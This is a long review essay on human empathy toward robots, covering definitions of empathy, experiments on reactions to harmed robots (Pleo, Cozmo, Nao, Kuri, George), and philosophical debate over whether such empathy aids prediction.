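# Empathy toward artificial agents and whether it helps predict their behaviour

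## What does it mean to empathise with a machine?

People respond to robots and computer programs in some of the ways they respond to one another. They flinch when someone kicks a robot, and they sometimes imagine themselves in a machine's position to work out what it will do next. Psychologists, philosophers and roboticists discuss these reactions as empathy toward artificial agents, which are robots or programs that select actions in response to their situation. Two recurring questions are whether people can represent a machine's vulnerability, such as its risk of damage, and whether empathising with a machine makes its behaviour easier to predict. Both are hard to answer as worded, because "empathy", "vulnerable" and even "understand" can each refer to several things, and one can be present without the others.

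An example helps to distinguish them. A delivery robot, a knee-high box on wheels, has to get from a raised pavement to a door below. A short ramp leads straight down, but it is wet from rain, and the robot may slip and fall. A longer route is roofed and dry. An onlooker sees the robot stop at the top and wonders which way it will go.

### Empathy and its relatives

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", a term from the theory of art. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* explains that Titchener had in mind the work of Theodor Lipps. Lipps held that looking at an object sets off inner processes like those of moving one's own body, and that the viewer then experiences them as if they were in the object. An onlooker who stiffens her own legs as the robot tips fits this account.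 Lipps also used the idea to explain how people recognise other minds, and most later research has focused on that use. Researchers have not settled on one meaning, and *Into Your (S)Kin*, a paper on the concept, cites the psychologist Daniel Batson's count of eight psychological states that have been called empathy.

Four terms are enough to describe the onlooker's responses to the robot on the ramp. *Affective empathy* is feeling something that matches or fits another's state while knowing that the state is the other's. When the robot's wheel slides, the onlooker feels a jolt of alarm and knows that it concerns the robot's position, not her own. *Cognitive empathy* is working out another's state or point of view without necessarily sharing a feeling, as when she reasons that the robot's camera sits low and may miss the film of water. *Sympathy* is concern for another's welfare, with or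 without empathy, as when she hopes the robot gets down undamaged. *Emotional contagion* is catching a feeling from others without recognising where it came from. If the people beside her gasped, she might grow tense before noticing the robot.

In life these tend to arrive together, which is one reason early researchers did not bother to separate them. Child development gives some grounds for thinking that they are different capacities all the same. Spaulding, Svetlova and Read, in *The Nature of Empathy*, trace a sequence in which newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, simple empathy appears in the second year as children learn to tell themselves from others, and sympathy matures later still, since it requires a child to hold down her own distress and attend to someone else's. (The first step is open to doubt. Some psychologists think that newborns cry at crying because it is a nasty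 noise.)

The best-known narrow definition comes from *The empathic brain*, by the philosopher Frédérique de Vignemont and the neuroscientist Tania Singer (2006). It sets four conditions for empathy: (1) the empathiser is in an affective state, meaning a state of feeling; (2) that state is "isomorphic" to the other person's, meaning that it matches; (3) observing or imagining the other's state caused it; and (4) the empathiser knows that the other person is its source. These conditions exclude several related phenomena. Someone who infers that a friend is anxious but stays calm fails the first condition, because they have no affective state of the relevant kind. Someone who feels sorry for a jealous friend fails the second, because they are not jealous themselves. A baby who cries because another baby is crying fails the fourth, because it does not know that its distress came from the other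 baby.

They defined empathy so strictly because they wanted to ask whether it is automatic, and with a broad definition anyone can answer that it depends on the level of empathy. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, a review of research on social abilities, still adopts their definition. The definition doesn't specify how closely two people's feelings have to match. They might share only the fact that they feel bad, or they might also share the intensity and the particular components of the feeling.

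According to Malinowska's *Can I Feel Your Pain?* (2021), the philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks de Vignemont and Singer's definition of empathy is too narrow, because people can empathise with someone's pain or with a touch on the skin, and neither is an emotion. This objection seems to be mostly about wording, since de Vignemont and Singer's own evidence includes brain scans of people watching a touch on someone's leg or a needle going into a hand. Goldman's wider position matters more when the target is a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him among those who think empathy covers a person's whole perspective, including beliefs and desires as well as feelings. A delivery robot may have no feelings to match, but it has a destination and a map, and an onlooker can try to see a ramp in light of those.

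Malinowska's own, more modest repair includes bodily sensations as well as emotions, requires the empathiser to be trying to understand the other's state, and still requires the two states to match in kind, though not in strength. The psychologist Martin Hoffman loosened the matching requirement. He required only that the empathiser's feelings suit the other's situation better than the empathiser's own. In Hoffman's sense, a person can empathise with a child who is playing happily, unaware of a grave diagnosis, by feeling sad. An onlooker's alarm could suit the robot's situation in the same way, though whether empathy needs a target that feels anything is a separate dispute.

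Loose use of the word "empathy" has already confused research on robots. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* (2022) cites a 2009 experiment by Riek and colleagues on "empathy" for robots of varying human likeness. After each film clip, the experimenters asked how sorry viewers felt for the protagonist, which is a question about sympathy. Viewers who scored higher on a standard questionnaire, the Empathy Quotient, did not feel sorrier. That questionnaire is mostly about how good people are at reading others and predicting their feelings, so there was little reason to expect a link. A 2018 study by Ceh and Vanman measured "empathy" partly by asking whether people agreed with the statement "I think this scenario is sad", but a person can agree with that without empathising with anyone in the scenario. Such results tell us something about how people react to robots, but findings about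 pity do not support claims about how well people understand robots.

### What "vulnerable" can mean

Someone who calls the delivery robot vulnerable may mean only that it can be damaged, for example by a fall that cracks its casing or bends an axle. She may mean that it has *damage avoidance*, a feature of its control system that represents the risk of damage and makes the robot act to reduce it. Or she may mean that it suffers when damaged, in the sense that being damaged feels bad to the robot. It is easy to infer each of these claims from the one before, but these inferences are unreliable.

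Suppose a robot's route planner picks the shortest path and does nothing else. The robot always takes the wet ramp because that route is shortest, and it sometimes falls. It can break, but nothing in its control system registers this. The difference between being fragile and avoiding damage matters for prediction as well as for terminology. An onlooker who thinks "it could break, so it will be careful" infers from the robot's fragility that it avoids damage, and so predicts the wrong route.

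Now suppose the designers add an estimate of how slippery each surface is and a penalty for falling. The planner adds the penalty to the length of each route and picks the route with the lowest total, so on wet days the robot goes under the roof. The robot then has damage avoidance in the full sense, but this calculation doesn't show that it dreads a fall or would hurt after one. Its choice of route also doesn't settle whether some machine might suffer.

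Even careful writers sometimes describe machines as if they had feelings. Malinowska states that robots cannot at present feel pain or emotion, but then describes a robotic rat with 32 million silicon neurons which, "feeling discomfort and pain", tries to get out of the water when it falls in. The rat's behaviour is evidence of a control system that gets it away from a bad situation, and the wording adds the feeling. Malinowska's other example is a robot that signals pain to trainee dentists while they practise drilling. This robot may not even avoid damage, because the signal is there to teach the student, and a machine could give it without any means of protecting itself from the drill.

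The three claims also need different evidence. A drop test shows whether the robot breaks. Reading the planner's code, or watching the robot on wet and dry days, shows whether it avoids damage. No comparable test exists for suffering. It is therefore best to use "vulnerability" only to mean that a machine can be damaged or lose function, without implying anything about what it feels.

### Predicting, explaining, feeling that one understands, caring

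The onlooker at the bus stop wants to know which way the robot will go. If she names a route before it moves, she has made a prediction, and someone could count how often she is right over many mornings. She does not need a reason. If she has seen the robot take the roofed route on every wet day so far, it is sensible to predict that route on the next wet day, even if she has no idea how the robot works.

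Explaining an action is harder, as an example from the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Goldman's essays, *Joint Ventures*, shows. Tamara is walking to the café. She may want coffee and believe the café sells it, or she may want a newspaper or be looking for a friend. Indefinitely many pairs of belief and desire would lead to the same walk. The reviewer uses this example against one version of simulation theory, the view that people understand others by using their own minds as a model, but the problem applies to anyone who reasons backwards from an action to its cause.

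The robot takes the dry route instead of the wet ramp. Its planner may have weighed the risk of a fall, its map may not include the ramp, or an operator may have closed the ramp for the day. Each explanation fits what the robot does this morning. Once the sun dries the ramp, however, a robot that weighs the risk of falling will use it, while one with the incomplete map will not. One correct prediction is therefore weak support for any particular explanation, and having the right explanation matters mainly when conditions change.

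Feeling that one understands a robot is also different from being able to predict what it will do. Matravers (2017), in *Recent Work in the Philosophy of Empathy*, discusses the philosopher Kendall Walton's proposal that to empathise is to use some aspect of one's own present state as a sample and judge that the other person feels "like this". The onlooker can picture hard little wheels on wet metal, feel a lurch in her stomach, and have the strong impression that she knows how it is for the robot. But she can't tell from that impression whether the sample is a good one. Matravers notes that Peter Goldie, who wrote widely on the emotions, doubted that anyone can reliably replicate the flow of even another person's thoughts and feelings. With a robot, the sample may correspond to nothing at all. The onlooker may have this impression and still predict the wrong route, while an engineer without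 it predicts the right one from the robot's logs.

All of this is distinct from caring. Malinowska notes that psychopaths often recognise other people's emotions accurately and use that knowledge for their own ends. De Vignemont and Singer describe the opposite case, in which someone helps a political prisoner escape out of hatred for the regime, without empathising with the prisoner. Similarly, the onlooker could carry the robot down the ramp without knowing which way it would have gone. Schmetkamp (2020), in *Understanding A.I*, separates strategic reasons for empathy from moral ones. Understanding what a robot perceives or intends may help people predict its next move, which gives them a strategic reason to empathise. Whether they owe it empathy is a moral question that a good record of prediction would not answer.

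More precisely, the question about vulnerability is whether people recognise that a robot can be damaged, and can tell whether its control system avoids damage, without having to assume that it suffers. An onlooker may see that the wet ramp is a hazard for the robot, but she still has to find out, or guess correctly, whether the planner takes that hazard into account.

De Vignemont and Singer propose that empathy lets us predict what a person will do faster and more precisely than perspective-taking without shared feeling, though they grant that the latter can also reveal what someone feels. Their reason is that sharing an emotion also stirs the motives and the readiness to act that go with it, so someone who shares another's fear is already half inclined to run. This is a proposal about people, not a measured result, and they add that accuracy depends on how similar the two parties' past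 experiences are. Someone who has never had vertigo can hardly empathise with a person terrified by a drop. The onlooker remembers slipping on wet ground, whereas the robot has a planner that may or may not contain a penalty for falling.

They also credit empathy with teaching observers about dangers around them, a second benefit that is easy to mistake for the first. Someone who sees another person burnt by a machine learns to avoid it. Similarly, an onlooker who winces as the robot's wheel slides learns that the ramp is slippery. This is useful if she plans to walk down the ramp herself, but it doesn't answer her question about the robot.

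Defining cognitive empathy too broadly risks making it trivial that empathy helps predict a machine's behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the term often covers any knowledge of another's mental state, however a person came by it. If this usage extends to machines, an engineer who reads the code of a robot's planner is empathising with the robot, and naturally that helps the engineer predict what it will do. A more informative test is whether people who feel with the robot, or imagine themselves in its place, predict its route correctly more often than people who have the same facts about it and do neither.

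## Do people register that a robot can be damaged?

Psychologists have mostly studied this question by harming a robot, or appearing to, in front of people and measuring their reactions. People show signs of physical arousal, report feeling worse and hesitate before striking the robot, although on most measures a person in the same situation affects them more. Outside the laboratory, the public reacted badly on social media when unknown attackers destroyed hitchBOT, a robot that had hitchhiked across several countries, according to an analysis cited in *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* (Chin, Haring and Kim, 2023). It is less clear how these reactions relate to vulnerability, because someone can be upset by a broken robot without having had any idea beforehand how likely it was to break.

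### Harm to a robot and harm to a person

Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, used electroencephalography (EEG) to record voltages at the scalps of 15 students as they looked at photographs of a human or robotic hand. Half of the photographs showed the hand being harmed, for instance by a knife cutting a finger. In the other half, the knife was a small distance away. EEG locates brain activity poorly but times it well, so the researchers could see when responses to the harmful photographs began to differ from responses to the harmless ones.

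Between 350 and 500 milliseconds after a picture appeared, harm made a detectable difference to the signal for human hands (p = 0.018) but not for robot hands (p = 0.381). Between 500 and 650 milliseconds, harm produced a stronger signal for both kinds of hand. Suzuki and colleagues interpret the later signal as a slow, controlled stage of empathy that works in much the same way for humans and robots. They suggest that the earlier signal is weaker for robots because people find it harder to take a robot's perspective.

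The evidence for that early difference is thin, as the researchers acknowledge. A significant effect for humans and a non-significant one for robots do not show that the two effects differ, and the direct test of that difference, the interaction, was not significant (p = 0.079). The sample of 15 people is also too small to establish that the later responses are equal. When the students rated the pictures afterwards, harm raised their ratings of the hand's pain and of their own discomfort more for human hands than for robot hands. Some of the brain's response may be unrelated to pain. At 300 to 350 milliseconds, the signal was larger for a cut robot hand than for a cut human one, and the researchers suspect this is because a knife cutting into a robot looks odd. The size of the students' brain responses also did not correlate significantly with their scores on two empathy questionnaires.

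People also react to robots that look nothing like a person. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), used Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur. Participants (40, according to the press account *Humans feel empathy for robots*) watched one video of somebody treating Pleo kindly and another of somebody torturing it. The torture video raised their physiological arousal and left them with more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and they expressed concern for the robot. But arousal accompanies anger and alarm as well as pity. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, cite a finding that a video of someone "torturing" a robotic dinosaur made viewers angry with the torturer, so some of the arousal may have had little to do with Pleo.

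The same group then used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, in *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI* (2014). Fourteen people watched a human, a robot and an inanimate object receive affectionate or violent treatment. Affection towards the human and the robot produced similar activity in the limbic system, a set of regions involved in emotion. Violence towards them produced different activity, which *Humans feel empathy for robots* reports as a sign of greater concern for the human. Similar activity is only modest evidence of similar feeling, because these regions respond to many things and 14 people is a small sample.

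The gap may exist because people have spent their whole lives around other people and almost no time around robots. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot* by sending people home with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot on tracks with a small screen for a face. Before and after five days with it, participants lay in a scanner and watched ten-second videos of a woman or a Cozmo with wires attached to the head. Each seemed to receive either painful or pleasant electrical stimulation. The team registered its hypothesis in advance and analysed data from 26 people.

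The design relied on repetition suppression, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when the same kind of thing appears twice in a row. If a region processes a robot's pain and a human's pain as the same kind of thing, it should respond less when one immediately follows the other. Cross and colleagues expected a larger reduction once people had got to know their robot, but found no such change in any of the seven regions they examined. In a secondary analysis, activity in a region that processes bodily sensation rose less over the week for the robot than for the woman, the opposite of what would be expected from familiarity.

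The participants' own answers did not change much either. Their median rating of how far the robot overlapped with themselves was 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 both times. They rated the robot's expressions as less intense than the woman's (2.6 against 3.9, where 5 is the most extreme), and the difference remained after five days of games. Five days is a short time to get to know a robot, and six of the 26 participants spent less than two hours with it in total, though excluding them did not change the scan results. The result fits the Pleo experiment, in which people who had spent ten minutes with the dinosaur beforehand reacted no differently from people who had never seen it.

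In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) used faces instead of hands and dinosaurs. They showed 39 students ten human and ten robot faces, either untouched or pierced by a needle, and asked how much pain each face was feeling. The students gave the human faces higher ratings with or without the needle, and the needle raised ratings by practically the same amount for humans and robots (interaction p = 0.997).

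The team also used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain. They found no difference between humans and robots, but they also found none between pierced and untouched faces. Since the measure didn't pick up a reaction to needles even in human faces, it can't tell us much about whether people feel equal empathy for robots. In students who tend to become anxious when others are in trouble, one part of the prefrontal cortex did respond more to pierced faces, both human and robot. That trait describes the observer's own unease, which is different from concern for the robot.

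### What strengthens the reaction

Time spent with a robot had little effect in these experiments, but reading a short text about it can have more. In an experiment by Darling and colleagues (2015), described by Wieringa and colleagues, people hesitated more before hitting a bug-shaped robot with a hammer if they had first read a story about its personal preferences and experiences. Hesitation was measured before any damage was done, and people who hesitated presumably expected the blow to have some effect. The story probably changed how much they minded hitting the robot rather than what they thought would happen to it, because people know what a hammer does without reading a story, and knowing a robot's preferences doesn't help them judge how strong its shell is.

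A robot's physical presence also seems to matter. In *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?* (2015), Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues had people play Sudoku with Nao, a plastic humanoid robot just over half a metre tall, controlled by a hidden operator. After five minutes, Nao began to twitch, stutter and talk nonsense. Following a script, it told the player that it had a virus and was afraid of losing its memory in the repair, and asked them not to alert the researcher. A bored-looking researcher came in anyway, pressed a supposed reset button on Nao's head and gave the player a questionnaire. Meanwhile, Nao restarted, introduced itself in a different voice and asked the player's name.

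On the questionnaire, players rated how strongly they felt each of 24 emotions, such as "alarmed", "compassionate" and "sad", for a total between 24 and 120. The 12 people who met the physical robot averaged 66. Another 13 saw an animated Nao superimposed on a live video of the table and averaged 56, and 14 who saw it on an ordinary screen averaged 55. In a separate comparison, people who played with a physical Nao that never fell ill also averaged 55. Perhaps the animated robot's misfortune hardly moved anyone, though Seo and colleagues did not set out to test that. The groups were small, and the animated robots looked smaller than the physical one and made no motor noise.

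In every version of the experiment, Nao stood to lose its memory, whether it was on the screen or on the table, and its body was never in danger. If the scores had reflected how vulnerable the players thought the robot was, they should have been similar across versions, unless players assumed that an animated robot would be easier to restore. The scores seem instead to have reflected how much the robot's presence affected the players.

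In *Robot Vulnerability and the Elicitation of User Empathy*, Frederiksen, Fischer and Matarić (2024) varied only the tone in which a robot described its own decline. In an online study, 220 people saw a picture of a small robot called Kuri and read its account of a shopping trip that was going wrong. At each of 24 steps, Kuri reported a problem, usually with its vision, and asked for help, and the participant clicked yes or no. One group read a sad version, in which Kuri was afraid it might have to be taken apart for repairs. A second read a funny version, and a third read plain status messages.

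Readers of the sad version went longer before their first refusal than readers of the status messages, and their odds of helping at all 24 steps were 3.29 times as high. (Frederiksen and colleagues describe this as a probability 3.29 times as high, which overstates it. If 20 per cent of the status-message group had helped at every step, odds 3.29 times as high would mean about 45 per cent of the sad-version group did, not 66.) The funny version made no reliable difference. The three groups did not differ when the researchers counted every yes, including those from people who refused and later relented.

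The groups also did not differ in how much empathy they reported on a questionnaire with items such as "I felt for the robot". The paper's abstract nonetheless states that the sad narrative determined whether participants felt empathetic, and a systematic review, *Is it possible for people to develop a sense of empathy*, repeats that the type of narrative influenced empathy. A safer conclusion is that a sad story kept people clicking yes for longer. In the team's pilot study, 87 per cent of those who helped said they felt sorry for the robot, which gives some reason to connect clicking with pity. But refusing ended the pilot session, and some people said they carried on out of curiosity.

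All three groups read about a robot that was steadily losing its functions. If they had decided whether to help by judging its condition, the tone should have made little difference. Participants who said they were familiar with robots agreed to help more often, which seems inconsistent with the Cozmo result. But the researchers did not assign familiarity, and people who already like robots may seek them out.

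### The harm-made mind

Seeing someone harm a being on purpose can lead people to credit it with more of a mind, and especially with more capacity for pain. Psychologists call this effect the "harm-made mind". Earlier experiments found it for a robot, a patient in a persistent vegetative state and even a dead person.

The usual explanation comes from the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people understand any moral act as involving an agent who intends something and a patient who undergoes it. When people see a villain, they expect a victim who can suffer. If the victim doesn't obviously have that capacity, they attribute it anyway, a step known as dyadic completion. A robot can therefore seem able to feel pain because people see it as the victim, whatever they know about how it works.

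Wieringa and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, with 429 and 677 people. Each participant read about a robot named George, which could either detect and show emotions or had no emotional abilities at all. A Dr Richardson either oiled George's circuits regularly or regularly stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Participants then rated their agreement that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These were the average ratings:

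| Description of George | Stabbed | Oiled |
|---|---|---|
| With emotional abilities, first experiment | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| Without emotional abilities, first experiment | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| With emotional abilities, second experiment | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Without emotional abilities, second experiment | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Harm raised the ratings in both experiments, but only by a few tenths of a point, and every average stayed well below the midpoint of 4. Most readers still disagreed that George felt pain, only a little less firmly. The description of George's emotional abilities affected the ratings more than the scalpel did. The scalpel had its greatest effect on readers' opinion of Dr Richardson, whom they judged much less kind and helpful for using it. Allowing for the other factors, harm accounted for 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in the pain ratings and 22 to 36 per cent of the variation in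 the ratings of Richardson's character.

The participants also rated 18 other capacities, such as whether George could feel fear or make plans. Overall, harm did not change these ratings, but a statistical model separated two opposing effects. Harm raised the pain ratings, and people who gave higher pain ratings attributed more mind in general, a positive indirect effect of 0.13 points in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. Among people who gave the *same* pain rating, however, those who had read about the scalpel attributed less mind, by 0.18 and 0.21 points. The researchers concluded that intentional harm both humanises and dehumanises a robot.

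Wieringa and colleagues offer three explanations for the negative part. Readers may deny the robot a mind to make the cruelty seem acceptable, as many people do with the animals they eat. They may at first feel that the robot is a victim, then decide on reflection that it is only a machine. Or they may find a robot with emotions eerie and play down its mind to feel more comfortable. As the researchers say, the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

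Another possibility is that the scalpel raised the pain ratings slightly and changed nothing else. If two readers both give George a 3 for pain, but only one read about the scalpel, she would have given a little less than 3 without it. She is therefore probably more sceptical about robots in general and will tend to give lower ratings for fear and the rest. A model that compares readers with equal pain ratings will then find a negative "direct effect" of harm, about as large as the positive one, and the two will cancel out. This is close to what happened in both experiments, so the rise in pain ratings is better supported than the dehumanisation.

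Even the better-supported half is a poor guide to how vulnerable a robot is. Wieringa and colleagues note from the earlier work that accidental harm does not have the same effect as deliberate harm on how people see a robot's mind. Yet a fall on a wet ramp can bend an axle just as a kick can. If people see a greater capacity for hurt only when someone is to blame, they are responding to cruelty, and most of the hazards a delivery robot meets do not involve cruelty.

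### Human-like cues and obliging participants

A sceptic would be partly right to suspect both that participants in these experiments respond to lifelike signals the experimenters added and that they give the answers the experimenters seem to want.

Cozmo is the clearest example of the first. Neither the robot nor the woman in the videos received any electrical stimulation, so the people in the scanner saw a display of pain without any actual damage. In one of its "pain" reactions, the robot rolled rapidly backwards, tilted the eyes on its screen and raised its lifting arms. The team chose this stock animation because pilot viewers had rated it as painful. In the EEG experiment, the robot hand had the same basic shape as a human hand, and Suzuki and colleagues propose a further test with a robot hand that has no fingers. While piloting the Sudoku scenario, Seo and colleagues found that it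 became more believable when Nao used phrases like "I don't want to forget". People generally empathise less with mechanical-looking robots than with human-like ones, according to the 2023 overview by Chin and colleagues.

None of these signals reliably indicates damage. A motor can burn out silently, and a designer can make a sturdy robot whimper at every bump. People who rely on these signals may worry about an undamaged robot and overlook a damaged one.

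As for the second suspicion, some of the procedures more or less told participants what to look for. In the EEG experiment, they periodically had to classify a picture as painful or not. Chin and colleagues asked their students how much pain a face "was feeling", and a cooperative student may rate a pierced robot's pain the way people answer questions about Hamlet's state of mind. Brain and skin measurements partly avoid this problem because few people can alter them on request, but the task can still affect them. Suzuki and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the late EEG response to painful pictures shrinks when viewers aren't attending to the pain. That late response is the one that human and robot hands had in common, so the task of looking for pain may have helped to produce it.

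Participants' wish to please the experimenters can't explain everything, though. Cross and colleagues showed their participants a film that introduced Cozmo as a "robot with personality", lent them one for most of a week and then asked again about its pain. The participants could easily have guessed what the experimenters hoped for, but their ratings did not rise. People who read Kuri's sad story could also have guessed that they were expected to report more empathy than the others, but they did not report more. Most of the people who read about Dr Richardson's scalpel still denied that George could feel it.

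### Concern after damage and anticipation of risk

Even if the reactions are entirely sincere, most of them are reactions to harm that has already happened. An onlooker who winces when a delivery robot falls on a wet ramp is showing concern, but may not have seen the risk when the robot stopped at the top and was likely to slip.

People can lack concern for a robot even when they think it notices what is happening to it. The 2023 overview by Chin and colleagues describes a study of children aged five to nine who abused a robot, apparently out of curiosity about how it would react. More than half said the robot could perceive the abuse.

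The EEG experiment shows how easily a design can miss people's anticipation of damage. Its "harmless" pictures showed the knife just short of the hand, so someone alert to the robot's vulnerability ought to sense danger in them too. But Suzuki and colleagues used those pictures as the baseline and looked for the extra response that the cut produced. Any sense of danger that both kinds of picture evoked would have dropped out of the comparison, so a viewer who reacted equally strongly to both would have looked indifferent.

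Other experiments also did not measure anticipation separately from the reaction to the event. In the Cozmo videos, the wires are in place for about four seconds before a light signals the stimulation, but the analysis treated each clip as a single event. Seo and colleagues gave players the questionnaire only after Nao's reset, although the players had known for roughly four minutes that it might lose its memory.

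A further difficulty is that questions about pain concern suffering, not whether a robot can break. A reader who considers George a delicate instrument that a scalpel would ruin, but thinks it feels nothing, has to answer 1. The low ratings therefore don't show whether people recognise that robots can be damaged, and higher ratings wouldn't either.

One small result concerns damage itself. Before the needle experiment, Chin and colleagues asked 63 people online for words to describe what each face was feeling. "Pain" was the most common word for the pierced robots, with 179 uses among 1,550 words, and also for the pierced humans. But "broken" was in the top ten only for the robots, with 35 uses. Some people described the robot's physical condition even though the question was about feelings, so at least some viewers see damage to a robot as damage. The result doesn't show whether they could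 judge how hard a knock the robot would survive.

None of the experiments described here tested whether people judged a robot's risk of damage correctly, because none measured how often a robot falls, or what its casing can withstand, and asked participants to estimate it. The Kuri experiment came closest to following a decision over time, but its failures were scripted and happened whatever the participant chose.

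This is partly because researchers have had other aims. Many want to build companion robots that people will keep using, so they ask whether people care about the robots. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots* (2025), a review by Cameron, Wagner and colleagues that draws on psychology, philosophy and engineering, has the same focus. It treats empathy for robots as a matter of "sharing experiences and feeling compassion", and asks whether such empathy makes sense, how engineers might build robots that elicit it, and whether dealing with robots could make human empathy more resilient. Researchers could answer all of these questions without learning whether compassionate people are good at telling which robots are about to break.

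Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. Cozmo's software reacts to the edge of a surface, and after five days its temporary owners may well have known what it does at the edge of a table. An experimenter could have asked them whether it would drive off and whether the fall would break it. Both questions have definite answers and don't require an opinion about pain. For the delivery robot, a researcher could film many descents on wet and dry ramps, stop each film before the robot sets off, and ask viewers to estimate the chance of a fall and the chance of damage. Giving some of the sturdy robots a pitiful voice and leaving some of the fragile ones silent would show whether viewers judge by the build or by the sound. Viewers who wince at every fall might still underestimate the risk, for example by putting the chance of a fall at one in twenty when it was one in two.

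## Is it empathy if the machine feels nothing?

Most of the psychologists who measured people's reactions to stabbed and tortured robots called those reactions empathy. The label is puzzling, because as far as anyone knows the robots felt nothing. Set out as an argument, the puzzle looks like this:

1. Empathy is a response to a mental state that somebody else is in.
2. Present-day robots and chatbots have no mental states.
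3. So nobody can empathise with a present-day robot or chatbot.

Anyone who thinks people do empathise with machines has to reject a premise of the argument. Philosophers have tried rejecting each premise, and some accept that people don't empathise with machines and look for another description of what the onlooker feels. The dispute is partly about what "empathy" means, but it also matters for prediction. If an onlooker's alarm corresponds to nothing in the robot, she can't use it to predict much about what the robot will do.

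### Imagination or illusion

Some definitions of empathy exclude machines. Elliott Sober and David Wilson require that the other party feels an emotion, that the empathiser believes this, and that it causes the empathiser to feel the same emotion. Misselhorn (2009), in *Empathy with Inanimate Objects and the Uncanny Valley*, argues that the belief is unnecessary even between people. Seeing someone in tears can make us sad before we form any belief about them, and children respond to other people's feelings before they can form beliefs about those feelings.

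Misselhorn also drops the requirement that the other party really feels something, and puts imagination in its place. Suppose a humanoid robot jerks its arm back from a flame. Its shape and movement are humanlike enough to activate the onlooker's concept of a human being. She doesn't apply the concept, because she would never judge that the robot is human, but its activation makes seeing the robot feel to some extent like seeing a person recoil. Misselhorn calls this "imaginative perception". It can cause distress because seeing a person recoil can.

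Misselhorn illustrates this with Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, in which Scottie dresses Judy up to look like Madeleine, whom he believes to be dead. He knows he is looking at Judy, but the sight feels somewhat like seeing Madeleine and stirs the emotions he had for her. Pretending is different, because someone can hold a banana to their ear and talk into it without the banana looking any more like a telephone. Misselhorn also doesn't think the onlooker pictures a human being alongside the robot.

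The more human features a robot has, and the more typical and noticeable they are, the stronger the effect should be. Misselhorn uses this to explain the "uncanny valley". The roboticist Masahiro Mori conjectured that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, but find them eerie when they are almost but not quite human. Misselhorn suggests that at that point the onlooker's mind repeatedly comes close to classing the robot as human and fails, so the robot seems alive one moment and dead the next. Mori's conjecture is doubtful, however. He never tested it, and when Karl MacDorman showed people 14 video clips of robots, their ratings did not reveal a single valley at any particular degree of human likeness.

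People also hesitate to hit robots shaped like bugs, which is a more immediate difficulty. The concept of a human being can't explain much of that hesitation. Misselhorn could say that a small resemblance is enough, as with a rag doll, or that some robots call up the concept of an animal instead. Either reply would weaken the link between empathy and human likeness but keep the basic mechanism.

The philosopher Josh Redstone thinks a perceptual illusion is a better comparison. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing opposite ways look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. In the same way, a robot may look frightened or alive to someone who knows that it is neither. Redstone concludes that people's reactions to robots are not genuine empathy, because he holds that empathy requires a real mental state in its target and that robots have none.

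Misselhorn had already rejected the illusion explanation because people who feel for an android do not believe it is human. But this only rules out illusions that people believe, and the Müller-Lyer lines look unequal even to people who have measured them and know they are equal. The remaining disagreement is narrow. Redstone holds that the robot looks frightened and that this appearance is false, while Misselhorn holds that the onlooker sees the robot correctly and that an imagined human affects the experience.

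Asking people to stop might distinguish imagining from an illusion. Most of us can stop imagining something at will, but no effort makes the two lines in the illusion look equal. However, Misselhorn says that this kind of imagining is not something people actively do, so it might resist effort too. In that case, little would distinguish it from an illusion.

Malinowska opposes both views and holds that the reaction is empathy in the ordinary sense. Her main argument draws on studies of empathy between people, which often show participants pictures of actors pretending to be in pain or afraid. If nobody can empathise with a robot because it only displays a feeling, then nobody empathised with those actors either, and we would have to discard or revise what we have learnt from such pictures. She proposes that the observer's state needs to match the state the robot expresses. She also points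 to experiments in which people's brains responded to needles entering a human hand but not a tomato, and suggests that robots evoke the same kind of response as the hand. This comparison is only suggestive because it draws on separate experiments.

The photographs show that the same psychological process can occur without a real feeling to empathise with, but not that it then succeeds as empathy. Researchers can likewise use flat pictures to study how people see depth, even though the pictures have none. Whether people can empathise with a machine that feels nothing therefore depends largely on what "empathise" means. A person can imagine a party that never took place but can't remember one, however vivid the impression. If empathising is like remembering, it requires a real feeling, and Redstone is right about robots. If it is like imagining, Malinowska is right. Ordinary usage seems to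 allow both.

Misselhorn's *Empathy and Dyspathy with Androids* divides everyday empathy into knowing what someone feels, feeling it too, and responding with compassion. Her theory is designed to make room for empathy with machines, but she sets the knowing aside for androids because they have no feelings to know about. This matters for prediction, because even on her theory an onlooker may feel a great deal for a robot without having found out anything about it.

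### Robots and characters in novels

Schmetkamp defends the idea of empathy with robots by comparing them to fictional characters. Few would deny that readers can empathise with characters who don't exist. Neither a character nor a robot has emotions, but both can express and represent them. She argues that readers take up a character's perspective, meaning the way the character perceives and judges the world of the story, even though an author invented it. People can likewise take up a robot's perspective even though engineers programmed it.

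Schmetkamp attributes a perspective to robots in several senses. A robot literally perceives its surroundings through cameras and other sensors. It has an epistemic and evaluative perspective because it "knows something and makes judgments about the world", and a motivational one because it acts on its beliefs. This perspective is more limited than a human's, and she does not claim that the robot has subjective experience. A delivery robot that detects a wet ramp, rates it as risky and turns towards the dry route would have a perspective in her sense.

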